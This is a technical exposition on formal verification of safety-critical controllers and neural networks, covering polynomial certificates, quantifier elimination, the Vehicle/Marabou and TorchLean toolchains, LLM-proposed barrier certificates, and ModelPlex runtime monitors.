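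Tactics handle the arithmetic in this proof, with `ring` or its equivalent proving the identity and `lra` or `linarith` proving each bound. The user has to split |r| < 1.25 into −1.25 < r and r < 1.25, because a linear tactic treats an absolute value as an unknown. The bound on the other side of the road then has the same multipliers. The user also has to set up the induction and apply the contract to the right pair of readings. Most importantly, someone has to think of y + v + w, because the tactics have nothing to prove without it and none of them would suggest it.

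Loosening the contract would break this claim. If it allowed deviations up to 1.5, a controller could always output x1 − 2·x0 + 1.4. Suppose the wind stays at 0 for two steps while the sensor reads 0.25 too high and then 0.25 too low. The car is at 0 and then at 0.9, with a sideways velocity of 1.25. A gust of 1 then takes it to 3.15, off the road.

### Sums of squares

Inequalities about scaling, speeds and energies soon involve products of variables, and Farkas' lemma no longer applies directly. The simplest certificate for a polynomial inequality uses the fact that squares of real numbers are never negative. For example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy holds because x² + y² − 2xy = (x − y)².

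A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, and a normaliser can check the equation. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (Zuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for finding the squares. The method forms a vector v of the products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree, such as 1, x and x² for a polynomial of degree 4. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals vᵀGv for some symmetric positive semidefinite matrix G, called the Gram matrix. Positive semidefinite means that vᵀGv would be nonnegative for any numbers in v.

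Take x⁴ − x² + 1. The term x² can come from x·x or from 1·x², so there is a choice to make. For any number g,

```
x⁴ − x² + 1  =  x²·x²  −  (1 + g)·(1·x²)  +  g·(x·x)  +  1·1
```

With g = −1, the middle product disappears, but x·x has a negative coefficient, so this choice proves nothing. Setting g = 1 turns the right side into (x² − 1)² + x², a sum of squares, which completes the proof. The matrix is positive semidefinite for every g from 0 to 1. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, searches for such matrices.

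The matrices grow quickly. With n variables and degree 2d, the list has (n + d)!/(n!·d!) entries. For 16 variables, that is 153 entries at degree 4 and 4,845 at degree 8.

Semidefinite solvers also compute in floating-point numbers, so their answers satisfy the equation only approximately. Rounding to fractions often repairs the answer, but not if the polynomial touches 0. For example, the only Gram matrix for (x − 1)² has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a solver returns 0.999999 in place of one of the 1s, the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite.

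In *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4*, Li, Xiong and Yang (2026) proved that a certain function of 4×4 matrices with nonnegative entries adding up to 4 is largest when all the entries are equal. The polynomial in their certificate has sixteen variables and is 0 at that matrix, so a small rounding error could leave any of the certificate's Gram matrices no longer positive semidefinite. They changed coordinates so that every square vanishes at that point automatically, which left matrices with room for rounding. They then rounded 136 small matrices to multiples of 1/1331, held those fixed, and corrected the one large matrix until everything added up exactly. Lean checked the resulting certificate, which has 152 squares in its main part and 16 in each of the 136 smaller parts.

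### Inequalities that hold only in a region

A wrapper's inequalities usually hold only under conditions, such as "the speed is between 0 and 30". Certificates for these resemble Farkas multipliers, but the multipliers are themselves polynomials. To show that p ≥ 0 wherever g1, ..., gm are nonnegative and h1, ..., hl are 0, it is enough to find an equation

```
p = σ0 + σ1·g1 + ... + σm·gm + q1·h1 + ... + ql·hl
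```

in which every σ is a sum of squares and every q is any polynomial. In the region, the terms with σ are nonnegative and the terms with q are 0. For x between 0 and 1, for instance, this equation proves x − x² ≥ 0:

```
x − x²  =  (1 − x)²·x  +  x²·(1 − x)
```

Theorems that guarantee such equations are called Positivstellensätze, German for "positivity theorems". Mihai Putinar's 1993 version guarantees an equation of the form above if p is strictly positive on the region and the conditions bound the region in a suitable way. Gilbert Stengle's 1974 version covers all unsatisfiable systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, but its certificates may also multiply the conditions by one another. Li and colleagues' solver found no usable certificate of degree 4 using the sixteen conditions individually, but it found one after they added the products of pairs.

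The theorems give no practical limit on the degree of the multipliers, so a search tries low degrees first and may have to stop without an answer. *IneqAgent* (2026) recovers Putinar's multipliers as exact fractions and passes them to Lean only after an exact check. When the region is a box, it also tries to write the polynomial as a nonnegative combination of fixed basis polynomials. It can cut the box into smaller ones, and the Lean proof must then show that the smaller boxes cover the original.

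Everyday tactics such as Rocq's `nra` and Lean's `nlinarith` use less computation. They multiply pairs of hypotheses, add the fact that certain squares are nonnegative, and pass the enlarged list to the linear method, which treats each product as a new variable. To prove x − x² ≥ 0, they need only the product of the hypotheses x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0. They can also prove that x² + y² = 0 implies x² ≤ 0, because they add y² ≥ 0 to the list. They fail when a proof needs a product that isn't on the list, but a user who can guess the missing square can supply it as a hint.

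### The Motzkin polynomial

Some polynomials are never negative and still aren't sums of squares. Theodore Motzkin published the first explicit example in 1967:

```
M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²
```

M is never negative because the average of three nonnegative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. The average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is therefore at least x²y², so x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 is at least 3x²y².

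Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials f1, f2 and so on. M has degree 6, and the highest-degree terms of squares can't cancel, so each f has degree at most 3. Setting y = 0 gives M = 1, so each f must be constant when y = 0, and likewise when x = 0. Every f therefore has the form a + xy·(b + cx + dy). The coefficient of x²y² in f² is b², so the values of b² would have to add up to −3, the coefficient of x²y² in M, which is impossible because squares of real numbers can't be negative.

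A tactic that searches only for sums of squares will thus never prove M ≥ 0, however long it runs. The remedy is to multiply M by something positive first:

```
(x² + y²)²·M  =  (x² − y²)²  +  x²y²·(x² + y² + 1)·(x² + y² − 2)²
```

Expanding the bracket x² + y² + 1 turns the right side into four squares, and a normaliser can confirm the equation. The equation proves M ≥ 0 everywhere except at the origin, and M is 1 there. Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial has a multiplier of this kind. Like the Positivstellensatz, his theorem doesn't guarantee that the multiplier is small or easy to find.

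### Quantifier elimination

The certificates above prove a bound that somebody has already chosen. A designer may want to know which bounds would work. For which k is the car safe if the contract only requires |r| < k? As a formula, the question is for which k the following holds:

```
for all r, e, e′, d:
if |r| < k, |e| ≤ 0.25, |e′| ≤ 0.25 and |d| ≤ 1,
then |r − 2e′ + e + d| < 3
```

Quantifier elimination turns a formula with "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. Here it gives k ≤ 1.25, the figure in the contract.

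A familiar example is that "a ≠ 0 and there is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0". Such details are easy to get wrong. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) prints the result as b² − 4ac > 0, which excludes x² = 0, whose solution is 0.

In the 1940s Alfred Tarski showed that quantifiers can always be eliminated from formulas built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. If every variable has a quantifier, the result contains no variables and is either true or false, so an algorithm can decide every such statement. Tarski's algorithm was too slow to be practical, because no tower of exponents of fixed height, such as 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, bounds its running time.

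In 1975, George Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition made quantifier elimination practical for small problems. It divides space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial of the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. For the single polynomial x² + y² − 1, the algorithm first finds the values of x at which the number of real roots in y changes, −1 and 1. These divide the x-axis into two points and three intervals. Over the middle interval there are five cells: the region below the circle, the lower arc, the inside, the upper arc and the region above the circle. There are three cells over each of the points −1 and 1, and one over each outer interval, for a total of thirteen.

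When there are more variables, the algorithm removes them one at a time, and each removal produces more polynomials of higher degree. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for n = 2 and over four billion for n = 5. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because some formulas have no equivalent without quantifiers that isn't enormous.

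### Trusting the algebra system

The programs that do this well are large computer algebra systems and solvers, which often give answers without a certificate. KeYmaera X, the prover that Prebet, Teuber and Platzer used for their highway car, sends its real arithmetic to Wolfram Engine or to the solver Z3 and accepts the answer. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "weak link" in an otherwise trustworthy proof.

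Tests of several tools gave each one formulas together with their negations and counted a contradiction whenever a tool reported both as true. They found 137 contradictions: 96 in Redlog, whose developers then fixed the bugs, and 41 in SMT-RAT, which in one of its modes ignored quantifiers without warning. Wolfram Engine and Z3 produced none, which is encouraging but far from a proof of correctness.

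An algebra system that returns a certificate does not have to be trusted, because the certificate can be checked. *MechGeo* (2026), which proves geometry theorems in Lean, uses Singular or SymPy to find the same kind of multipliers that Rocq's `nsatz` looks for. An example is a simple certificate for a claim that something exists. Formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" are harder to certify, because the example may have to depend on the other variables.

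The alternative is to verify the elimination algorithm itself. Scharager and colleagues did this in Isabelle/HOL for virtual substitution, which handles variables that appear at most squared. Take "there is an x with x² = 2 and xy² + 2y + 1 = 0". Substituting √2 for x gives √2·y² + 2y + 1 = 0, but the language of the formulas has no square roots. The algorithm uses the fact that A + B√c = 0 holds exactly when AB ≤ 0 and A² = B²c, and produces

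```
y²·(2y + 1) ≤ 0   and   2y⁴ = (2y + 1)²
```

with a similar formula for −√2. For inequalities, it tests a point far to the left of all roots and points just to the right of each root, which together represent every interval between them.

The formalisation is about 23,000 lines long. Its exported program solved 304 of 378 benchmark problems within 30 seconds each, compared with 322 for Wolfram Engine restricted to the same method. Redlog, Z3 and the unrestricted Wolfram Engine each solved nearly all of them. A verified program can therefore compete on formulas of low degree, which include many that arise from braking and steering.

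Verified algorithms that cover every formula don't scale yet. Kosaian, Tan and Platzer (2022), in *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*, report that their algorithm "appears to hang on all but the simplest univariate examples". One reason is that it examines impossible cases, such as y² < 0. They intend it as a step toward faster methods. Virtual substitution can also run first, so that the algorithm handles only what remains. Cohen and Mahboubi had already verified Tarski's algorithm in Rocq, mainly as a theoretical result. Mahboubi had also implemented cylindrical algebraic decomposition in Rocq, but without a correctness proof. When Kosaian and colleagues wrote, only the one-variable case of that method was fully verified.

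### Certificates from language models

Language models can propose certificates too. Zuo and colleagues trained a model on over a million polynomials paired with sums of squares. The model proposes an approximate sum of squares for a new polynomial, a numerical method refines it, rounding makes it exact, and Lean checks the result. They tested this method on 522 problems with up to ten variables. AI agents did all the work for *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026), including writing the manuscript. The paper's evidence consists of the certificates, exact checks and the Lean theorem.

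Both projects start from a given inequality. In the car proof, the hard part was finding the invariant from which the inequalities come. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Given a system's equations, the model proposes a function whose sign or decrease would prove the system safe or stable, and a control policy if the system needs one. It may propose a barrier function B, which must be nonnegative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing over time wherever it is 0. The states with B ≥ 0 then form an invariant, since no path can leave them.

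One of their examples has two state variables, x and y, and two control inputs that must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed B = 1 − x² − y² and a policy for both controls. Solvers confirmed that the controls stay within their limits and that B has the right sign in both regions. The last condition, that B increases on the circle x² + y² = 1, contains a cosine, and the one suitable solver ran out of time. The model then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. In that proof, `ring` shows that the rate of increase is

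```
2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (x²/5 − 7/5)·xy + (2/5)·(1 + cos x)·y²
```

On the circle, the first two terms are at least x² and y², so their sum is at least 1. The third is at least −0.7 and the last is never negative. `nlinarith` combines these bounds to prove that the rate is at least 0.3.

The program around the model turns each proposal into a fixed list of conditions and tests them on sample points to discard bad proposals early. It then sends each condition to a solver or to Lean. The program returns any counterexample to the model, which has up to five attempts. When the model writes a Lean proof, it can't change the theorem. The program rejects proofs that contain a placeholder for a missing step or use any axiom beyond Lean's standard ones.

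Cao and colleagues tested this on 105 systems and verified 81. A single proposal without feedback was enough to verify 63. With feedback, the method verified 57 using only solvers and 60 using only Lean. On the 51 systems that at least one of five earlier methods supports, those methods verified 19 by their own standards, which sometimes leave out a neighbourhood of the origin or allow a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those results held under the exact conditions, while the new method verified 40. Of 26 Lean proofs that failed on the first attempt, the model repaired 21 when it received sorted error messages and search results from Mathlib, and one when it learned only that the proof had failed.

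The model doesn't need to be trusted because a correct checker rejects bad proposals. If B is positive somewhere in the unsafe region, for example, the condition that it be negative there is false, and the checker won't accept a proof of it. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean, once for all systems, that the conditions imply safety or stability. A poor model therefore wastes time and leaves systems unverified, as happened with 24 of the 105, some of which may well be safe. People still have to describe the system correctly.

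When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, the program accepts the answer without a kernel check. Of the 296 conditions for the 81 verified systems, 253 depend on such answers, including every condition for the 41 systems with purely polynomial formulas. The solvers are therefore part of the trusted base, as they are in KeYmaera X. Using Lean alone, the model proved 30 of the 41 polynomial systems, taking an average of 512 seconds each, while the solvers handled all 41 in under two seconds each.

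## Where the network's own contract comes from

The proof of the car's invariant applies the controller's contract to each pair of sensor readings, but it doesn't show that the trained network satisfies the contract. In principle, showing this takes only more linear arithmetic. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies ReLU, which outputs the larger of 0 and its input. (Smooth functions such as the sigmoid need other methods.) A network with one input and two ReLU units shows what a proof involves:

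```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − b
```

This network limits x to the range from 0 to 1. To prove y ≤ 1, a tactic can split on whether each ReLU's input is positive:

- If x ≤ 0, then a is 0. Since b is never negative, y is at most 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then a is x and b is 0, so y is x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, then a is x and b is x − 1, so y is exactly 1.

Each case contains only linear inequalities, so `lra` or `linarith` can find the multipliers.

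As with conditionals, the number of cases grows too quickly, and twenty ReLU units can produce over a million. Daggitt and colleagues verified a small network that sets doses of an antibiotic. Its 192 hidden units can produce up to 2^192 cases, a number with 58 digits.

A handwritten program can have as many conditionals, but its programmer can usually state what each function should do, prove that as a lemma, and then ignore the function's code. There are no obvious lemmas of this kind for a network's roughly 9,000 weights.

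Even storing a network in a proof assistant is hard, too. Daggitt and colleagues report in the *Vehicle* paper that the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers have handled networks with up to millions. They also count 3,500 operators in the format of PyTorch, a popular training library, compared with three in earlier attempts to verify trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

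Marabou avoids checking most of the cases. It first computes bounds on each unit's input over the region in question, and doesn't split units whose input can't change sign there. It splits the others one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the constraints contradict each other. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues used it to verify the car's 20,000-node network in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. That time isn't a good guide to harder problems, because the network has only two inputs and its designers call its size "complete overkill".

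### One specification for training and verification

Without a tool such as Vehicle, an engineer has to write the contract once as a goal for training, again as a query for the verifier and again as a statement in the proof assistant. Only the engineer's care then ensures that all three mean the same thing. A single Vehicle specification replaces all three. The specification for the car takes about twenty lines. It declares the controller as a function without giving its weights, defines the input scaling and states the contract.

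Networks often fail to learn a contract from examples alone, so Vehicle can turn the contract into a training loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. As before, let r be the quantity that the contract limits, c + 2·x0 − x1. A simple loss for one pair of readings is

```
max(0, |r| − 1.25)
```

If both readings are 2 and the network outputs 0, then r is 2 and the loss is 0.75. If the network outputs −2 instead, the loss is 0. Training samples many pairs of readings from the permitted range and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the contract, since the loss can be 0 on every sampled pair and positive on pairs between them. Daggitt and colleagues trained the antibiotic network this way, but not the car's network.

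Vehicle then compiles the same specification into queries for Marabou, which searches for values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. To prove that the contract always holds, Vehicle asks for values that break it. There are two ways to break it, r ≥ 1.25 and r ≤ −1.25, so there are two queries. The variables are the network's own inputs, u0 and u1, which are the readings after scaling. Since u = (x + 4)/8, Vehicle can replace every x with 8u − 4, which gives this for the first query:

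```
0.09375 ≤ u0 ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ u1 ≤ 0.90625
c + 16·u0 − 8·u1 ≥ 5.25
```

In the second query, the last line is c + 16·u0 − 8·u1 ≤ 2.75. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the contract. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so the engineer sees a pair of sensor readings at which the controller fails.

Vehicle rejects specifications that contain nonlinear constraints or mix "for all" with "there exists", because Marabou can't handle them. Some specifications are over 300 lines long, and the multiplication that makes a constraint nonlinear may be several definitions away from the constraint itself. Vehicle therefore runs its type-checker a second time with different rules and uses the result to explain where the multiplication came from.

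### A workaround for strict inequalities

The car's contract requires |r| to be strictly less than 1.25. This happens to suit Marabou, which handles strict inequalities poorly, because it searches for violations of the contract, and the opposite of r < 1.25 is the non-strict inequality r ≥ 1.25.

The antibiotic network has a less convenient contract. If C is the drug concentration in the blood and D is the dose the network chooses, the contract for one patient is approximately

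```
C + 0.0415·D ≤ 30
```

where the second term is the highest concentration that the new dose can add. To prove this, Marabou would have to search for C + 0.0415·D > 30. If it searches for ≥ instead, it finds C = 30 with D = 0. A patient at the limit who gets no more of the drug is exactly what the contract allows, but the verifier would report the network as faulty.

Daggitt and colleagues say in a footnote that they had to adapt the specification, and their generated Rocq file shows how. It has one contract for concentrations up to 29.7, with < in place of ≤. For concentrations from 29.7 to 30, it requires only that the dose be less than 0.001.

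These two contracts together are slightly weaker than the original. At a concentration of exactly 30, they allow a dose of 0.0009, which could raise the concentration to about 30.00004. The patient wouldn't notice, but these assumptions are too weak to prove "at most 30". The original contract would follow from the two new ones if a line of wrapper code withheld the dose whenever the network's output was below 0.001.

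### The contract inside the proof assistant

Finally, Vehicle translates the specification for the proof assistant. In Rocq, the contract is an axiom and `controller` is an opaque function, with a type but no definition to compute with. The Imandra version works the same way.

In Isabelle/HOL, the contract is an assumption of a locale, a named context whose assumptions have no effect outside it. An axiom in Rocq, by contrast, is available to every proof that loads the file.

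Proof assistants such as Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which somebody has to prove. The condition of an if-statement, such as "x ≤ 0", has to be a Boolean. "For all x, the network's output is positive" has to be a proposition, because the proof assistant can't compute it. Machine learning engineers may not know the distinction, so the Vehicle language has a single type for both, and the compiler works out which is meant when it translates a specification for the proof assistant. If the specification applies "not" to both, the compiler produces two versions of the function.

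Daggitt and colleagues report how many lines of code each proof assistant required. A tensor here is an array of numbers, such as a network's inputs.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other supporting code | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Translator in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Uses the proof cache | yes | yes | no | no |

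Vehicle's code for training and verification is about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 lines of Python. Adding support for another proof assistant takes little work by comparison, and a project can choose the one with the best library for its physics. The antibiotic proof uses Rocq because it needed a library for derivatives and exponentials.

Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle therefore uses the proof cache in the last row, which stores the verifier's results on disk with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. When Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle, which only compares the hashes. If somebody has retrained the network since the last verification, the check fails. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't have this connection, so a proof there would still go through after the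 network had changed.

The cache protects the network file better than the contract. In the 2022 version, Daggitt and colleagues note that a careless or malicious user could edit the contract in the generated Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change. Changing 1.25 to 0.5, for example, would give Agda a stronger contract than the one Marabou had verified. Vehicle also stored a fingerprint of the Agda file, but Agda provided no way for it to identify the calling file.

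### A correct theorem about the wrong network

If no function could satisfy the contract, the axiom would be a contradiction, and Rocq would then accept a proof of anything, including that the car is safe without steering. One example is enough to rule this out. The function

```
controller(u0, u1) = −16·u0 + 8·u1 + 4
```

always outputs x1 − 2·x0 when its inputs are the scaled readings, so r is always 0. The car's axiom is therefore consistent. For the antibiotic device, the trained network itself is the example.

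However, consistency does not show that the network in the car satisfies the contract. Rocq has no information about `controller` except the axiom, so the safety proof would be the same if Marabou had rejected the network, if nobody had run Marabou, or if a technician had installed last year's version. The theorem would still be correct in all these cases, because it is about a controller that satisfies the contract, but it would give no assurance about the car.

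The same happens if the code in the car scales the readings differently from the specification. Suppose the network computes the function above, but a programmer leaves out the brackets, so the wrapper computes x + 4/8. The output is then 8·x1 − 16·x0, which is eight times too strong. With both readings at 1 metre, it is −8 instead of −1. If there is no wind and the car is not drifting, the next step takes it from 1 metre on one side of the centre to 7 metres on the other, which is past the edge of the road at 3 metres.

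A short test can catch this mistake. The scaling should turn −3.25 into 0.09375 and 3.25 into 0.90625, which is the upper bound in the Marabou queries. Without the brackets, 3.25 becomes 3.75. An engineer can run the test on the code in the car and also prove both equations in the proof assistant, where each proof takes one line.

Tests of this kind are useful because the proofs about Vehicle don't fully cover its translation to proof assistants. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the training loss and the verifier queries agree with the specification, but they did not formalise this translation. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof for one step of it, which separates Booleans from propositions, and assumes that the type-checker is correct. After that step, a separate program for each proof assistant prints the result as text, and a lost pair of brackets would be an error in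 the printing.

A mistake in the specification can also make it too easy to satisfy. In the 2022 paper, Daggitt and colleagues print an intermediate form of the car's contract with the condition 3.25 ≤ p0 ≤ −3.25. No number meets this condition, so every network would satisfy the contract. The final queries have the bounds in the right order, which suggests the mistake is only in the text. To guard against such mistakes, one can test the contract on a function that should fail it. A controller that always outputs 0 breaks the real contract, since r is 3 when both readings are 3, but it would pass with the reversed bounds.

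The antibiotic study contains a similar discrepancy. Its contract depends on how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Daggitt and colleagues print a command that sets absorption to 3.5 and elimination to 4.5, but the generated Rocq file has the two values swapped. This may also be a slip in the text, but if the rates really were swapped, the error could be serious. With the rates from the command and the remaining constants from the file, the contract becomes roughly C − 0.03·D ≤ 30. A larger dose would then appear to lower the concentration, and the contract could let a network prescribe any amount.

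Such a mix-up is less likely to go unnoticed because Vehicle takes the Rocq file's values from the cache, which stores the values the verifier used. The Rocq proof also has to show that the file's constants are good approximations of certain exponentials of the two rates, which would be false if the rates were swapped, so the proof would fail. This kind of check is worth the extra work wherever a proof can recompute a number instead of assuming it.

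### Proofs from the verifier

The verifier remains in the trusted base even if the translation is perfect. Komendantskaya writes that even complete network verifiers, which should be able to settle every query, have bugs and numerical errors that an attacker could exploit. Verifying the verifier isn't realistic, because mature verifiers are large programs that run on several platforms and keep changing.

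The alternative is a certificate. When Marabou finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network once. When it reports that there is none, it has to provide evidence, and the small network from the start of the section shows what this looks like. To prove y ≤ 1, the certificate assumes y > 1 and splits on the sign of x and then, if necessary, on the sign of x − 1:

```
x ≤ 0:                a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so y > 1 gives 0 > 1
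x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1:      a = x and b = 0, so y > 1 gives x > 1
x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1:      a = x and b = x − 1, so y > 1 gives 1 > 1
```

The certificate is a tree of case splits with a set of Farkas multipliers at the end of each branch. A checker has to confirm that the branches cover all possibilities and that each set of multipliers produces a contradiction.

Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou in C++. It's much simpler than Marabou, but it uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody had proved the C++ code correct. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, which can run a program with exact arithmetic and prove theorems about it. According to Komendantskaya, this was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Her overview gives no network sizes or running times for either checker, so it doesn't show whether the Imandra checker is slower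 or limited to smaller networks. The certificate can be large, because a proof with a million branches needs a million sets of multipliers.

A checked certificate proves that one query has no solution over the real numbers. Somebody still has to trust that the query matches the contract and that the program that read the network file read it correctly. The certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

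Vehicle doesn't use these certificates yet. In Isabelle/HOL, a user with a definition of the network and a proof of its contract could already substitute both into the locale, and every theorem in the locale would then hold without the assumption. Daggitt and colleagues also plan to use the Imandra checker to import Marabou's proofs. In either case, the proof assistant would need the network's weights, which Vehicle has so far kept out because of their size.

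### Networks defined in Lean

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) puts the network itself into the proof assistant. A network in TorchLean is a list of basic operations, each with a mathematical definition in Lean. A contract is then a statement about a defined function, and no axiom is necessary. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a layer with 64 inputs if the previous layer has 65 outputs.

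This removes a conversion that often causes trouble. Normally an engineer trains a network in PyTorch, exports it to an exchange format and gives that file to the verifier. George and colleagues list ways the conversion can change the network's meaning, such as different conventions for padding the edges of an image, or an export that records only the branch the program happened to take. The verifier may then prove a property of a network that differs from the one in use.

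TorchLean proves contracts by computing bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number with a range. For the network y = a − b above, let x lie between 0 and 2. Then a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the computed range for y is −1 to 2. This range is correct but wider than the true one, 0 to 1, because the method treats a and b as unrelated although both depend on x.

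A method called CROWN keeps track of this dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines in x:

```
a = x
x − 1  ≤  b  ≤  x/2
so   x − x/2  ≤  y  ≤  x − (x − 1)
```

The lower bound is x/2, which is at least 0 here, and the upper bound is 1, so CROWN gets the exact range. It is fast because it needs no case split. On larger networks the lines fit less well, and the bounds may be too weak to prove a true contract.

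Plain interval analysis can't prove the car's contract, because the contract compares the network's output with its inputs. For the function −16·u0 + 8·u1 + 4, r is always 0. But interval analysis bounds the output and 2·x0 − x1 separately, each between −9.75 and 9.75, so it can only show that r is between −19.5 and 19.5. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou for Vehicle partly because interval-based verifiers couldn't handle such contracts.

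In TorchLean, Lean can compute the bounds itself or check bounds from an outside program. George and colleagues tested both on 30 problems. The task in each was to determine whether small changes to an image would change the answer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Lean proved none of them with intervals and 6 with each of two versions of CROWN, which took 14 and 23 seconds. An outside program that also tuned the lines found bounds for 13 in about 8 seconds, but these count as proved only once Lean has checked them.

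Even the 6 are not theorems in the strict sense of the earlier sections, because the test used the processor's floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean's kernel can't reason about those. George and colleagues list this fast arithmetic as an assumption. TorchLean also has its own definition of 32-bit floating-point numbers, for which Lean can prove that the computed ranges contain the true values.

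That precision slows the computation. One stage of a test with a neural controller of width 100 searches for states in which the controller breaks its stability condition. With ten candidate states and a single search step, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's own floating-point numbers, roughly 80,000 times as long.

Checking bounds takes far less computation than searching for them. For a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer, George and colleagues computed the bounds with an outside program and checked them in Lean. The classifier classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. Lean confirmed for 318 of them that changing each pixel by up to 0.02 would not alter the answer, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image. A linear classifier is about the easiest network to verify because it has no ReLU units, so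 there are no cases to split.

TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but the code that does this is outside Lean's logic. Engineers can test whether it agrees with the definitions in Lean, but until somebody proves that it does, the agreement is an assumption in the trusted base.

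## Monitors derived from a safety proof

A network can be proved in advance to meet its contract only if it does so for every input. A monitor instead checks each output as the network produces it, and the wrapper replaces any output that fails the check with a fallback already proved safe, such as braking.

To check an output, a monitor only has to evaluate a formula on a few numbers, so the size of the network doesn't matter and the wrapper doesn't need access to the weights. However, unlike a proved contract, a monitor finds a fault only once the device is running, and it's useless without a fallback, which some devices don't have.

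Choosing the condition to monitor is the hard part. The monitor has to reject any action that would break the safety proof's invariant before that action is carried out. Checking the invariant itself is too late, because the proof guarantees nothing once the invariant is false. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank that must not overflow. The invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, where x is the water level and m is the highest level allowed, and it fails only once the tank has overflowed. The monitor therefore has to check the inflow f before the valve moves. If the controller runs at least once every ε seconds, f must be at most (m − x)/ε. For example, with room for 1 more litre and up to 2 seconds until the next decision, the inflow can be at most half a litre per second.

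### A logic for programs and physics

A proof that this condition is right has to cover both the code and the water. Differential dynamic logic, which the prover KeYmaera X implements, describes both in one program. Its programs have these parts:

```
x := e        set x to the value of e
x := *        set x to any number
?F            continue only if F is true
x′ = e & F    let x change at rate e for any length of time
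              during which F stays true
a; b          run a, then b
a ∪ b         run either a or b
a*            run a any number of times, or not at all
```

The free choice x := * stands for the controller, about which the proof assumes nothing. One step of the water tank is

```
f := *;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);
t := 0;  (x′ = f, t′ = 1  &  x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε)
```

On the first line, the controller picks any flow that passes the test. The second line starts a clock and lets the level change at rate f until the clock reaches ε at the latest. The safety claim is

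```
if 0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0, then [step*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

The square brackets mean "after every run". A run can stop after any number of steps and at any moment within a step, so the claim covers every moment, with no time limit.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the level x is between 0 and m before a step. After t seconds, the level is x + f·t. If f is negative, the level has fallen, but the model excludes levels below 0. If f is positive, then f·t is at most f·ε, which is at most m − x, so the level is at most m. The argument works for any controller whose choices pass the test.

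The model excludes any run that fails a test. If no flow could pass the test, the model would have no runs beyond its starting state, and the safety claim would be true but worthless. The designer must therefore make sure the controller always has an allowed choice. For the tank, f = 0 passes whenever x ≤ m, which also makes it a natural fallback.

### From the model to a formula on two states

The proof applies to the real tank only if the real controller and the real water behave like some run of the model. Sensors provide snapshots of the level, the flow and the clock. ModelPlex, the method that gives Mitsch and Platzer's article its title, starts from a formula about two snapshots in a row, where x⁺ is the later value of x:

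```
⟨step⟩ (x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺)
```

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run", so the formula is true exactly when the model can explain the change. A wrapper can't evaluate it quickly, because it contains a free choice and a differential equation. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it before deployment, one proof step at a time, until only arithmetic is left:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
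x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
x ≥ 0,   x⁺ ≥ 0,   0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

The first line comes from the controller's test, the second from solving the differential equation, and the third from the limits on the physics. Every step of the simplification leaves the formula equivalent or makes it stricter, so two snapshots that pass the arithmetic test always match a run of the model. Slow operations such as quantifier elimination happen during the simplification, so the wrapper only has to insert numbers.

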